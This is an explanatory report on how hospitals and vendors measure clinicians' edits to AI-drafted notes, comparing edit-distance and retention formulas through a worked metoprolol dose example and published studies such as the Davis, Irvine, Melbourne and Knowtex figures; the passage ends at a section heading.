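# Measuring how much reviewers change AI-drafted documents

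## What is compared when a professional edits an AI draft

Doctors, lawyers and police officers increasingly start their documents from AI drafts. The professional reads the draft, changes what needs changing and takes responsibility for the result. If both versions are saved, a computer can compare them and count the differences, as some hospitals and software companies now do. People treat a low count as proof that the software writes well or saves time, and a high count as proof that the professional was careful.

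In this report, the *draft* is the text the AI system shows to the professional. The *reviewer* is the professional who may edit that text and is responsible for the outcome. The *final version* is the text the reviewer signs, sends or files.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians reported using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, 30% for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 19% for draft replies to patients' messages. According to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals that use records software from Epic, the country's largest vendor, had adopted an *ambient scribe* by June 2025. This is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. The hospital figure is generous because it includes health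 systems that were still installing the software and counts every hospital in a system as having adopted whatever the system had bought.

### From draft to final version

With the patient's consent, the clinician records the visit on a phone. A large language model then turns the conversation into a formatted note, which the clinician reviews, edits and signs, as *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* describes. The software leaves out small talk but keeps details such as a relative's recent cancer diagnosis, an example from KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*.

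An AI draft may come in separate sections. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied two commercial scribes at the University of California, Irvine, in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* The software drafted up to four sections (history of the present illness, physical exam, results, and assessment and plan), and clinicians inserted the ones they wanted. A signed note there may therefore include both sections that began as AI text and sections that the clinician typed alone, and only those that began as AI text can be compared with a draft.

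Replies to patients follow the same process on a smaller scale. The patient writes through the portal, the clinic's secure messaging site, and the system drafts an answer. The clinician edits and sends the draft, or ignores it and starts from a blank box. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* separates replies that clinicians started from a blank box from those they started from the draft, and then separates out the cases in which less than a tenth of the draft survived. A hospital that leaves the blank-box replies out of its edit rate excludes the drafts that clinicians declined to use at all. There may be many of these, since *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes low use of drafts in live pilots and a near-universal need for edits before sending.

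A discharge summary is the document a patient's next doctor reads to learn what happened in hospital. The system drafts it from the record of the whole stay, including the admission note, daily progress notes, test results and drug lists, rather than from a single conversation. Often a junior doctor edits the draft and a senior one signs it, so two people may have changed the text before it is sent. Comparing the first draft with the final version does not separate their changes.

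Contracts raise a different difficulty because the other party also edits them, sometimes for weeks. The system drafts clauses or a whole agreement from the lawyer's instructions, a template and perhaps the other side's last proposal. The lawyer then revises the draft and sends it to the other party. For measuring review, the final version is the text the lawyer sent. The signed contract also includes changes made in negotiation, and comparing the draft with it would count the other side's changes as corrections to the system's work.

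### What has to be stored

Comparing the two versions requires a saved copy of the draft. A reviewer who types into a draft overwrites it, so the system has to set a copy aside first. Some laws on police reports now require departments to keep that copy. It has to match what the reviewer saw on opening the document. The final version also has to be taken at a fixed moment, such as the signature or the click on "send". Otherwise, when a doctor amends a note a week later because a test result has come in, the change will look like a correction of a bad draft.

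Irvine kept an archive of every AI-drafted section and its final version from September 2024 to August 2025. Guo and colleagues sampled 314 pairs from it, from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. Paired texts also let researchers study other questions, such as how clinicians replace lay phrasing in the drafts with clinical vocabulary, which Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) traced in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*.

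*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis in 2024, in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. The vendor calculated how much of each note the physician had changed, but because of technical problems it could supply the figure for only 960 individual notes. Of those, 935 came from family practice and internal medicine, and none came from dermatology, endocrinology or obstetrics. The pilot's edit figure is therefore based almost entirely on two specialties, and it is unknown whether physicians changed the other 6,585 notes to a similar extent.

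Besides the two texts, an analyst needs to know who the reviewer was. Otherwise the analyst cannot distinguish a badly drafted note from an ordinary one reviewed by a physician who edits heavily. The analyst also needs time stamps showing when the draft appeared, when the reviewer opened it and when the reviewer signed it. Two notes may contain identical changes even though one reviewer signed after eight seconds and the other after eight minutes. Record systems usually hold this information in an *audit log*, the time-stamped record of what each user opened, typed and signed. Dates also matter because vendors update their software, and an edit rate that drops in April may reflect a new release in March.

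Even with all of this, the analyst knows what changed and who changed it but can only guess why. Guo and colleagues had neither the audio nor any statement from the clinicians, and they concede that they cannot determine the reason for any given edit.

### One draft, three final versions

Suppose a clinician has decided to start a patient on metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure, at 50 mg twice a day, but the scribe's draft has the wrong dose. Below are the draft and three possible final versions.

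| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Draft | Patient denies chest pain. Start metoprolol 25 mg twice daily. Follow up in two weeks. |
| Final A | Patient denies chest pain. Start metoprolol 50 mg twice daily. Follow up in two weeks. |
| Final B | Pt denies chest pain. Start metoprolol 25 mg BID. RTC in 2 weeks. |
| Final C | Patient denies chest pain. Start metoprolol 25 mg twice daily. Follow up in two weeks. |

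"Denies" is the ordinary way to record in a chart that a patient reports not having a symptom, and it doesn't imply suspicion. "Pt" means patient, "BID" means twice a day (from the Latin *bis in die*), and "RTC" means return to clinic.

In Final A, the reviewer corrects the dose and changes nothing else. This is a *substantive edit*, one that changes what the document says in a way that matters clinically or legally. In Final B, the reviewer rewrites the note in the shorthand that many doctors prefer but leaves the wrong dose in place. These changes are *stylistic edits*, which alter wording, format or tone but not meaning. The wrong dose is a *retained error*, an error in the draft that remains in the final version. In Final C, the reviewer signs the draft unchanged, with the same retained error.

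The example is artificial, but similar edits occur in real notes. The categories that Guo and colleagues used to code real notes include a dose correction, from "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug), and an abbreviation, from "right arm" to "R arm". Taylor and colleagues list an improper dose in the plan among the errors that physicians rated 4 on a scale of potential harm from 0 to 5. The third sentence is harmless here because the clinician did ask for a follow-up in two weeks, but KFF Health News gives such a plan as an example of something a scribe might invent.

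The texts don't show how the 25 got there. The clinician may have said "fifty" and the software transcribed it wrongly, or the clinician may have said "twenty-five" and then settled on 50 after checking the chart once the patient had gone. In the second case, the correction in Final A is an *ungrounded edit*, one that adds or changes content using information the AI system never had. The patient needs the 50 in both cases, but the vendor can address only the transcription error, because the later decision was never spoken.

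### Four things a count might show

People usually count changes to measure something else: the errors in the draft, the reviewer's diligence, the reviewer's preferences, or the work left after the software finishes. These four things differ in the metoprolol note.

Errors are the simplest case. All three final versions come from the same draft, which contains one error, so a sound measure of draft errors must give the same result for all three. A count of changes gives a different result for each. To find errors, someone must check the draft against something other than the final version, such as the recording, the chart or the clinician's memory of the visit. Taylor and colleagues used short surveys to ask physicians about 356 drafts. The physicians reported an accidental omission in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and material wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. They judged that 19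 of the drafts contained an error that posed a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected it. Each physician judged drafts of their own visits, with no second reader, but they were asked about errors, whereas Guo and colleagues worked from the edits and verified neither the original drafts nor the clinicians' revisions.

A diligent reviewer reads closely enough to catch what is wrong. The *detection rate* measures this as the proportion of errors in drafts that reviewers notice and correct, so again somebody has to find the errors first. The reviewer behind Final B appears to have worked hard but missed the one error that mattered. The reviewer behind Final C may have read every word and missed a wrong digit, or may have read nothing. A careful reviewer would also have left the draft unchanged if it had been correct. Omissions are harder to catch because, as *For the record* points out, the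 reviewer has to recognise what is absent, with no wrong word on the page to notice. More generally, Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told KFF Health News that "humans stink at maintaining vigilance over time."

Preferences account for Final B, and interviews suggest that they account for much of real editing too. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, asked 30 clinicians at Irvine why they change drafts. Twenty-six talked about making the note more professional or quicker to review, and 17 about protecting the accuracy of the record. One wanted "melena" where the scribe had written "black stool". We can't derive a ratio of taste to error from these figures, because they are counts of clinicians who raised a theme, not of edits, and because 25 of the 30 also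 described adding specialty detail, some of it information that the draft should have contained.

Some edits do not fit a single category. A clinician told the interviewers that one cannot write that neuropathy is due to diabetes, only that it is "likely due to" diabetes. That edit could be a correction, legal caution or professional habit, or quite possibly all three. Taste can also lead reviewers to edit less. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises work by Tai-Seale and colleagues on replies to patients, where examples showed physicians keeping the pleasantries in the drafts while changing the substance.

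The amount of text changed is a poor guide to the time and attention a reviewer must still give a draft. Replacing 25 with 50 takes a second, but knowing to do it may require a search through the chart. Final B needs more typing but hardly any thought. Final C needs no typing, though reading it properly would still have taken time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which editing each draft note took a mean of 4.5 minutes, and says the editing burden is rarely measured.

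### Why hospitals, vendors and regulators want different answers

A hospital buys an AI scribe largely to save clinicians time, so it cares first about how much work remains after the scribe drafts a note. TechTarget's *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience* reports on a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American health systems, in which adopting a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patients. A few more minutes spent correcting each note would erase that modest saving. Guo and colleagues also link the editing burden to the software's financial return in the introduction to their interviews.

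Doctors' preferences are valuable to the vendor because the next version of its software can learn them. The Irvine clinicians asked to set how wordy a draft is and what it includes, and Guo and colleagues recommend controlled learning from each clinician's past edits. Final B is useful for that purpose because it records how one doctor likes a plan to look. The vendor also has a commercial use for a low count, whatever the reason for it.

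A regulator that permits AI drafting on condition that a professional reviews every draft needs evidence of diligence, meaning that the reviews happen and that they stop errors. Time saved and tidy abbreviations are not evidence of either. Physicians seem to want some of this scrutiny themselves. In an American Medical Association survey, their top regulatory priorities included clear liability rules for errors and monitoring of AI tools after they reach the market. A count of changes would be a poor measure for such monitoring, because it gives opposite results for Final B and Final C even though both put the same wrong dose in the record.

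One number is often used for several of these purposes. Taylor and colleagues use the percentage of each note that physicians edited as a secondary indicator of note quality. They also propose to watch for notes with heavy editing or none, as an early sign of changes in physicians' vigilance. A fall in the percentage could therefore mean that the software has improved or that physicians have stopped checking. The team is looking into correlating the vendor's edit percentage with physicians' own ratings of the notes. This would help assess quality but would do little to assess vigilance, since the ratings come from the same physicians whose attention is in doubt.

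## Character and word edit distance

The simplest way to count changes is *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final version. Its usual form is the Levenshtein distance, which Vladimir Levenshtein introduced in 1965 for work on error-correcting codes. Each edit counts as 1, regardless of how it affects the meaning, and the unit can be a character or a word.

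The use of edit distance to estimate a reviewer's effort comes from machine translation, where translators correct a program's output. In 2006 Matthew Snover and colleagues introduced the translation edit rate, which is the number of word edits divided by the length of the reference translation, with a moved phrase counted as one edit.

### Calculating the distance

A program finds the distance by solving the problem for short pieces of the two texts first. Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i characters of the draft and the first j characters of the final version. Turning i characters into nothing takes i deletions, and turning nothing into j characters takes j insertions, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. In every other case, D(i, j) is the smallest of these values:

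- D(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes a character of the draft
- D(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts a character of the final version
- D(i−1, j−1) + c, where c is 0 if the two characters match and 1 if one has to replace the other

In Final A, for example, the reviewer corrected the dose from 25 to 50. The draft's digits label the rows of the table, and the final version's digits label the columns.

| | (nothing) | 5 | 0 |
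|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The first row and first column follow from the rule about empty text. The cell for the draft's 2 and the final version's 5 is 1, because the shortest way to turn one into the other is a single substitution. In the cell below, both characters are 5, so the value is the same as in the cell diagonally above and to the left. That value is 1, for deleting the 2 and keeping the 5. The bottom right cell gives the edit distance, which is 2.

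Edit distance is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one text into another, so it can be much smaller than the number of keys the reviewer pressed. The character edit distance from 25 to 50 is 2, because the change can be made by replacing both digits, or by deleting the 2, keeping the 5 and adding a 0. The doctor may instead have deleted the whole line and typed it again.

The same method works for words, with one word per row and column. Comparing a 2,000-character note with a final version of the same length, character by character, requires a table of four million cells, which a computer can fill quickly.

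### Diffs and common subsequences

Programmers compare versions of a file with diff tools, most of which look for the *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of words or characters that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Anything outside that series counts as a deletion if it is in the draft and an insertion if it is in the final version. There are no substitutions, so replacing one word counts as two edits. The diff algorithm that Eugene Myers published in 1986 finds the shortest possible list of insertions and deletions, and it is fast when the two texts are nearly alike.

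The longest common subsequence of the metoprolol draft and Final B is nine words long, "denies chest pain Start metoprolol 25 mg in weeks". Turning the draft into Final B by only deleting and inserting words takes ten operations, six deletions and four insertions. The Levenshtein distance in words is only 6, because it counts four of the deletions and the four insertions as four substitutions, which leaves two deletions.

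Many tools join neighbouring deletions and insertions into a single "replacement". If a tool treats each unbroken run of changed words as one replacement, Final B has three: "Patient" becomes "Pt", "twice daily Follow up" becomes "BID RTC", and "two" becomes "2". If the tool counts the full stop after "daily" as a separate word, the middle run splits and there are four. Guo and colleagues ran a word-level Myers diff on their 314 pairs from Irvine and reported 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements. Comparing those totals with another hospital's requires knowing how each tool groups its changes.

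Unlike an edit distance, a diff shows where the changes are. The Irvine coders worked from side-by-side views with each change highlighted, and a hospital that wants people to read the edits needs something similar.

### The metoprolol note

Final A, which corrects the dose, has a character edit distance of 2 from the 86-character draft, or 2.3%. Its word edit distance is 1 from the draft's 15 words, or 6.7%.

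Final B has a character edit distance of 28 from the draft, or 33%. Changing "Patient" to "Pt" takes 5 edits, "twice daily" to "BID" takes 11, "Follow up" to "RTC" takes 9, and "two" to "2" takes 3. The word edit distance is 6 out of 15, or 40%. Final C was signed unchanged, so both distances are 0.

By characters, then, the harmless rewording scores fourteen times as high as the correction of the dose, and by words six times as high.

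Edit distance depends on the length of a change. Inserting a decimal point to turn 25 mg into 2.5 mg reduces the dose tenfold but adds only one to the character edit distance, while rewriting a polite closing sentence may add sixty.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, describe edit distances as "coarse proxies" for clinically meaningful edits. From a collection of 30,000 encounters recorded with a commercial scribe, they estimate that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contain at least one ungrounded edit, such as a test result that never reached the software. Edit distance counts these edits too, so a long addition makes the draft look poor even if the draft was a faithful account of everything said in the room.

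### Choices that change the score

Hospitals and vendors can calculate the "edit distance" they report in different ways. The table gives the results for the metoprolol note under several of these calculations.

| Calculation | Final A | Final B |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, divided by length of draft | 2 of 86 (2.3%) | 28 of 86 (33%) |
| Characters, divided by length of final version | 2 of 86 (2.3%) | 28 of 65 (43%) |
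| Characters, ignoring capitals | 2 of 86 (2.3%) | 26 of 86 (30%) |
| Words, divided by length of draft | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Words, divided by length of final version | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Words, with each full stop as a word | 1 of 18 (5.6%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| Words, insertions and deletions only, divided by length of draft | 2 of 15 (13%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

Final B scores much higher in every row, so no choice of settings makes the measure work on this example. The settings do matter when someone compares two hospitals or two products, because changing them moves Final B's score from 30% to 67%.

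The choice of normalisation, meaning what the edit distance is divided by, can decide the outcome of a study. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared two accounts of the patient's stay for each of 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York, one written by a language model and one by the patient's own doctors. Ten junior doctors edited both kinds without knowing which was which. On average they changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the doctors' text, a statistically significant difference. These percentages are character distances divided by the length of the longer version, original or edited.

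Before dividing by length, the average edit distance was 617 characters for the model and 782 for the doctors, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .63). The model's accounts were also longer, at 282 words against 226, so the clear result after division depends partly on the model having written more. Small and colleagues divided by length to make the comparison fair, which is reasonable if the longer text contains more information but favors the model unfairly if the text is just wordy. For example, a draft that needs 100 characters changed scores 10% if it is 1,000 characters long and 5% if it is 2,000.

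Dividing the edit distance by the draft's length can give a result above 100%. If a reviewer adds thirty words to a ten-word draft, the result is 300%, while dividing by the final version's length gives 75%. Dividing by the length of the longer text, as Small and colleagues did, keeps the result at or below 100%.

Formatting and punctuation changes can easily add more to the edit distance than a correction does. If the reviewer puts each of the three sentences of the metoprolol draft on its own line, two spaces become line breaks and the distance is 2 characters, the same as for correcting the dose. Removing the three full stops gives a distance of 3, and typing the first sentence in capitals gives 21. Analysts often strip out capitals, punctuation and spacing before comparing texts to remove this noise. But a program that strips every punctuation mark also turns 2.5 mg into 25 mg, so a tenfold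 dose correction is not counted.

Moving text also raises the edit distance. Suppose the reviewer moves "Follow up in two weeks" from the end of the draft to the beginning. Levenshtein distance has no operation for a move, so the five words count once as deletions and again as insertions. That makes 10 edits in a 15-word note, or 67%, even though the note contains the same words as before. The translation edit rate would count the move as one edit. Clinicians reorganise drafts, and a doctor who likes the plan at the top of the note will have a high edit distance every day without correcting anything.

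### Tests against clinicians' judgement

The most direct test is from 2022, when note-writing models were much weaker. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) asked five general practitioners to listen to recordings of 57 mock consultations. For each consultation, every doctor corrected five notes, four written by summarisation models and one by the consulting doctor. The researchers timed the corrections, and the doctors listed each note's incorrect statements and omissions.

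The team then tested how closely 18 automatic measures followed these results, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the notes in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The simplest measure, character-level Levenshtein distance between the original note and the corrected one, had the highest correlation with correction time, at 0.78. BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare words by their meaning in context, reached 0.69. Word error rate, a form of edit distance that counts words, reached 0.63.

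That is less surprising given that the corrected note came from the editing the researchers were timing. The correlation for Levenshtein distance fell to 0.55 when they compared the drafts with the consulting doctor's own note, and to 0.45 when they used the evaluators' own notes on the recording. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) suggests that results like these occur because there is no single perfect note to use as the standard. A hospital can avoid needing a perfect note by comparing each draft with its final version, but each reviewer's version then becomes the standard for that draft.

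Edit distance correlated less strongly with mistakes than with time. Its correlation with the number of incorrect statements was about 0.56, only slightly above the 0.52 for the number of sentences in the note, presumably because a longer note has room for more mistakes. A ratio of kept text did better, at up to 0.75. For omissions, edit distance reached 0.70, compared with 0.18 for note length. Omissions take longer to fix, and Moramarco and colleagues suggest this is because typing in a missing statement is slower than deleting or changing a wrong one. Adding a missing statement also changes more characters, so edit distance gives an omitted sentence about smoking more weight than a wrong digit in a dose.

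Even these correlations are probably higher than a hospital would find today. The researchers averaged the five doctors' results for each note, which smooths out individual differences, whereas a hospital usually has one reviewer per draft. The doctors agreed only moderately about which notes took longest to edit and how many incorrect statements they contained, and they agreed less about omissions. They were also told to produce an accurate and relevant note, while a doctor in clinic can rewrite to suit personal preference.

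The notes that the models wrote were poor, with an average of 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions each, so there was a lot to correct. The Davis physicians, by contrast, reported omissions in only a minority of their drafts. When most drafts have few errors or none, more of the variation in edit distance is likely to come from style, specialty and habit.

An earlier pilot, *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues, 2021), showed how much the amount of editing depends on the doctor's habits. One doctor changed drafts only when something was substantially wrong, while another edited them extensively. A third became so frustrated with one draft that they pasted their own note over it. The edit distance between that draft and the pasted note would measure how similar two separately written notes were, not how many errors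 the doctor had found.

The newer studies use better models or more realistic documents, but neither counted the errors in the drafts before editing. At NYU, senior doctors compared the edited accounts without knowing who had written the originals. They rated the model's accounts more complete. On confabulations, meaning invented or mistaken entries, they rated the doctors' accounts better in 52 of 200 comparisons, the model's in 19, and neither in 129, though most of the differences were slight. The junior doctors had changed the model's accounts less, yet more of these errors remained in them. Small and colleagues had given the junior doctors ten minutes to read each chart and three to edit each account, so some of the low edit distance may reflect mistakes that nobody had time to find. The team took the smaller percentage as a sign of higher quality, which the ratings support for completeness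 but not for accuracy.

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a model worse by training it first on summaries written by doctors, then training each new generation on the output of the one before. Two physicians edited 100 of the resulting discharge summaries, 25 from each of four generations, until they were fit for clinical use. Average edit distance was 56.8% for the first generation, 65.4% for the second, and 87.6% for the third and fourth, so it clearly rose as the drafts got worse, at least when both physicians were trying to repair them. The physicians agreed fairly well on how much needed changing (intraclass correlation 0.705, where 1 is perfect agreement).

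### Watching for a sudden change

Edit distance is best suited to flagging abrupt changes in drafts, a use that the study by He and colleagues supports. It takes little computation and gives the same result every time, so a hospital can calculate it overnight for every note. If a vendor releases an update on Monday and the median edit distance doubles by Friday, somebody should read a sample of the new drafts. A sudden fall should also be checked, since reviewers may have begun to sign notes without reading them.

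The comparison should cover the same clinicians and the same kinds of note before and after the update. Taylor and colleagues report that physicians in the Davis pilot changed, on average, from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words in their drafts, so a few heavy editors who start using the scribe that week could raise the overall average on their own. The hospital also needs to keep its settings fixed. Even then, an alarm may be trivial. For example, edit distance will jump if the update adds bullet points that most doctors delete, even though the drafts are as accurate as before.

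A dangerous change can also raise edit distance by far too little to set off the alarm. Suppose the update puts a wrong dose in one note in fifty, and reviewers correct each one by changing two characters. Average edit distance then rises by 0.04 characters per note, and it doesn't rise at all if reviewers miss every wrong dose.

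## The share of the draft that is kept

Some vendors report how much of a draft clinicians keep instead of how much they change. The *retention ratio* is the proportion of the draft's text that remains in the final version. At least two formulas are called "percent retained", so the figure may not equal 100% minus the edit distance. For some notes, one formula gives a perfect score while the other gives a very poor one.

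### Two formulas with the same name

The vendor in the University of California, Davis pilot used this formula, which Taylor and colleagues give in their methods:

retained = 1 − (word-level edits ÷ words in the final version)

Each word that the clinician adds, deletes or substitutes is one edit.

In *KnowBench*, Kang and Zhang (2026) propose a different formula, which they call Effort Reduction. Both work for Knowtex, a company that makes an AI scribe.

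Effort Reduction = draft tokens kept ÷ all draft tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To decide which tokens the clinician kept, Kang and Zhang find the longest common subsequence of the two versions, as most diff tools do. Words the clinician adds do not affect the result.

The table applies both formulas to the 15-word metoprolol draft, treating each word as one token. The last two rows are new final versions.

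| Final version | Davis formula | Effort Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Final A (dose corrected) | 1 − 1/15 = 93% | 14/15 = 93% |
| Final B (rewritten in shorthand) | 1 − 6/13 = 54% | 9/15 = 60% |
| All 15 words kept, 100 words added | 1 − 100/115 = 13% | 15/15 = 100% |
| Only the first four words kept | 1 − 11/4 = −175% | 4/15 = 27% |

The formulas agree on Final A because the clinician replaced one word with another, which kept the length the same. They give different results when the length changes. In the last row, the clinician made 11 deletions and left a four-word note, so the Davis formula subtracts 11/4 from 1 and gives a negative result. Dividing by the length of the longer text, as Small and colleagues did with characters, would give 27%.

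Taylor and colleagues subtracted the vendor's figure from 100% and called the result the percentage of AI-generated words that physicians changed. That description is accurate only if the physician adds nothing. In the third row, it would mean that the physician changed 87% of the AI-generated words, although all of them are still there. The averages for individual Davis physicians therefore include whatever they added to their notes.

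The two formulas can give very different results on notes from a real hospital. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, counted the words in 248 notes at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne. The scribe drafted 44,589 words, and clinicians deleted 2,274 and added 18,140, so they kept 95% of the drafted text. The Davis formula gives 62%, using the 54,140 words that the study reports for the final notes. The published totals are inconsistent, since the draft minus the deletions plus the additions comes to 60,455 words, but the two results differ by at least 20 percentage points whichever one of the totals is wrong.

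Two vendors could advertise retention figures of 95% and 62% for the same notes, so a hospital can't compare products by these figures unless it knows how each vendor calculated them.

### Whether additions should count

DeepScribe, another scribe company, uses a third calculation, the "Minimally-Edited Note Rate", which Oleson (2024) defines in *DeepScore* as the percentage of notes in which the clinician substituted fewer than 10% of the words. The company reported 95.0% for about 135,900 notes from the first half of 2024. Additions and deletions don't affect this rate. Final A, with one word in 15 substituted, counts as minimally edited, as do the note with 100 added words and the note from which the clinician deleted 11 of 15 words. Final B doesn't count as minimally edited, even though its changes correct nothing.

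Oleson leaves out additions because clinicians often add things that nobody said during the visit, and Jeong and colleagues' estimate of ungrounded edits supports this. He also leaves out deletions, because clinicians sometimes remove relevant, accurate text for their own reasons.

The Melbourne notes suggest the opposite. Clinicians there made 872 separate additions, and for 722 of them (83%) the information was already in the transcript. The software had left it out of the draft, or at least left out the detail the clinician wanted. The exact percentage is uncertain because Akhlaghi and colleagues used an automated method to match additions to transcripts, and at least one author was affiliated with the company that supplied the scribe. But the Davis physicians also reported omissions more often than any other kind of error. Reviewers usually correct an omission by adding text, and a formula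 that ignores additions doesn't count those corrections.

An addition can also reverse what the draft said. If a clinician changes "Start metoprolol" to "Do not start metoprolol", every word of the draft stays and Effort Reduction is 100%, provided the program ignores capitals. Smaller changes of this kind seem to be common. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) reports that when clinicians replaced a passage, they introduced hedging more often than they removed it. Adding "likely" before a diagnosis keeps every drafted word but makes the diagnosis less certain.

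### The system-authored share

The retention ratio can reasonably leave out additions if a second figure accounts for them. The *system-authored share* is the proportion of the final version that came from the draft. Like Effort Reduction, it uses the number of words kept as its numerator, but it divides by the length of the final version.

The share of the final version that comes from the draft is 14 of 15 words (93%) for Final A and 9 of 13 (69%) for Final B. If the clinician keeps the whole draft and adds 100 words, this share is 15 of 115 (13%), although retention is 100%. If the clinician keeps only the draft's first four words and adds nothing, the share is 100%, although retention is 27%.

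A vendor could raise retention by making its drafts shorter, or raise the system-authored share by making them longer. If the scribe writes only "Patient denies chest pain" and the clinician types the other 11 words of the note, retention is 100% and the system-authored share is 27%. If the scribe instead writes down everything anyone said, it may supply every word the clinician wants, for a system-authored share of 100%, but retention falls because the clinician has to delete most of the draft. Readers can detect either strategy if they see both figures.

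In Melbourne, the system-authored share was between 66% and 78%, depending on which of the published totals is wrong. The median number of deleted words per note was zero, so at least half of the notes would score 100% on Effort Reduction. Retention alone would make it look as if those clinicians had almost nothing left to do, but the median number of words they added was 50, in notes with a median length of 203 words.

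Neither figure says whether the text is right. Final C, which the clinician signed with the wrong dose, scores 100% on both.

### Knowtex's 97.99%

The largest published retention figure is Knowtex's own, from a preprint about its product. In September 2026, Kang and Zhang reported Effort Reduction of 97.99% across more than one million signed encounters in 13 specialties at anonymous healthcare organisations, over more than six months. They present KnowBench as a benchmark that other companies can use, and they want to apply the same ratio to billing codes, orders, chart summaries, patient summaries and decision-support recommendations. So far they have published a result only for visit notes.

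The 97.99% figure doesn't count formatting edits, which affected 2.3% of the drafted tokens. Subtracting those as well gives 95.7%, which Kang and Zhang call a lower bound. Neither figure includes the time spent reading, so the name "Effort Reduction" overstates what they measure. Kang and Zhang accept that retention must track measured review time before anyone can interpret it as effort saved, but they publish no review times.

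The share of the draft that clinicians kept ranged from 98.9% in nephrology and 98.8% in general surgery to 96.9% in psychiatry and 96.8% in psychology and primary care. Kang and Zhang describe this range as narrow, but primary care clinicians removed or rewrote about three times as much of the drafted text as nephrologists did (3.2% versus 1.1%).

The paper also sets out a six-item checklist, which Kang and Zhang consider the minimum for comparing systems. Their own release meets only part of it.

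| Checklist item | Published with the 97.99%? |
|---|---|
| Period measured and number of encounters | Yes |
| Share of drafts shown to clinicians, and share of those that clinicians signed | First part only: clinicians saw every draft |
| Completeness (the system-authored share) and the minimum allowed | No |
| Treatment of formatting edits | Yes |
| Unit of text and method of alignment | Yes: tokens, longest common subsequence |
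| Distribution across encounters | No |

Kang and Zhang say that Knowtex collects the missing figures and is withholding them. Each could change how a buyer reads the headline. People outside the company need the system-authored share to tell whether clinicians added a few words to each note or several paragraphs. They also need the signing rate to tell how many drafts clinicians abandoned. Those drafts may well have been the worst ones, but they don't lower the score because the calculation includes only encounters that ended in a signed note. The clinicians are also a selected group, because those who disliked the product and stopped using it contributed few notes or none.

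### Text that nobody meant to edit

Kang and Zhang concede the most damaging criticism of their 97.99% figure, which is that a reader can't tell whether it describes substantive clinical text or "templated content the clinician never intended to touch". Their system also bases each draft partly on the patient's previous signed note, so some of the retained text was carried forward from an earlier visit.

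Clinical notes already contained a lot of templated and copied text before AI scribes arrived. Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) studied notes at Oregon Health & Science University in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*. In 2018, on average, 55.9% of a note's text came from templates, while clinicians copied another 14.7% and typed the remaining 29.4%. In the median note, 58.8% of the words appeared in the same order in the same author's previous note on that patient.

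The more boilerplate a vendor includes in an AI scribe's drafts, the closer the share of words kept gets to 100%, provided clinicians leave the boilerplate unchanged. Suppose 700 words of a 1,000-word draft are standard headings, normal findings and history from the last visit, and the clinician changes only 20 of the 300 new words. The share kept is 98% for the whole draft but 93% for the part that describes today's visit.

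The specialty results would fit this explanation. Kang and Zhang point out that psychiatry and psychology have the least templated notes, and argue that corrections should be concentrated there if the measure works. But those specialties would also come last if templates were raising the other specialties' scores. In Oregon, too, primary care notes had the largest typed share of any specialty group, at 33.8%. That is suggestive at best, since surgical notes came second at 29.8% and general surgery is near the top of Knowtex's list.

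Text that survives unchanged may also be out of date. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) examined 173 notes written in 2022 by junior doctors in intensive care at the same Oregon university in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*. A single reviewer checked the copied passages against sources such as test results, drug administration records and signed orders, and found 521 errors in 149 of the notes (86%). One doctor had copied a sentence from a two-day-old note saying there was no new imaging, although the patient had had two scans in the previous 24 hours. If an AI scribe carried the same sentence forward and the clinician signed it again, it would count in the scribe's favour as retained text.

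Hospitals could separate old text from new. The record system in Oregon labels every character of a note with one of 12 sources, which Grattan and colleagues grouped into copied, templated and directly entered text. If AI drafts had similar labels, an analyst could calculate retention for the new text alone. Kang and Zhang say that a breakdown by section, with history and assessment separated from templated structure, would answer the question for Knowtex's notes, but they don't publish one.

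### Averages by length and by document

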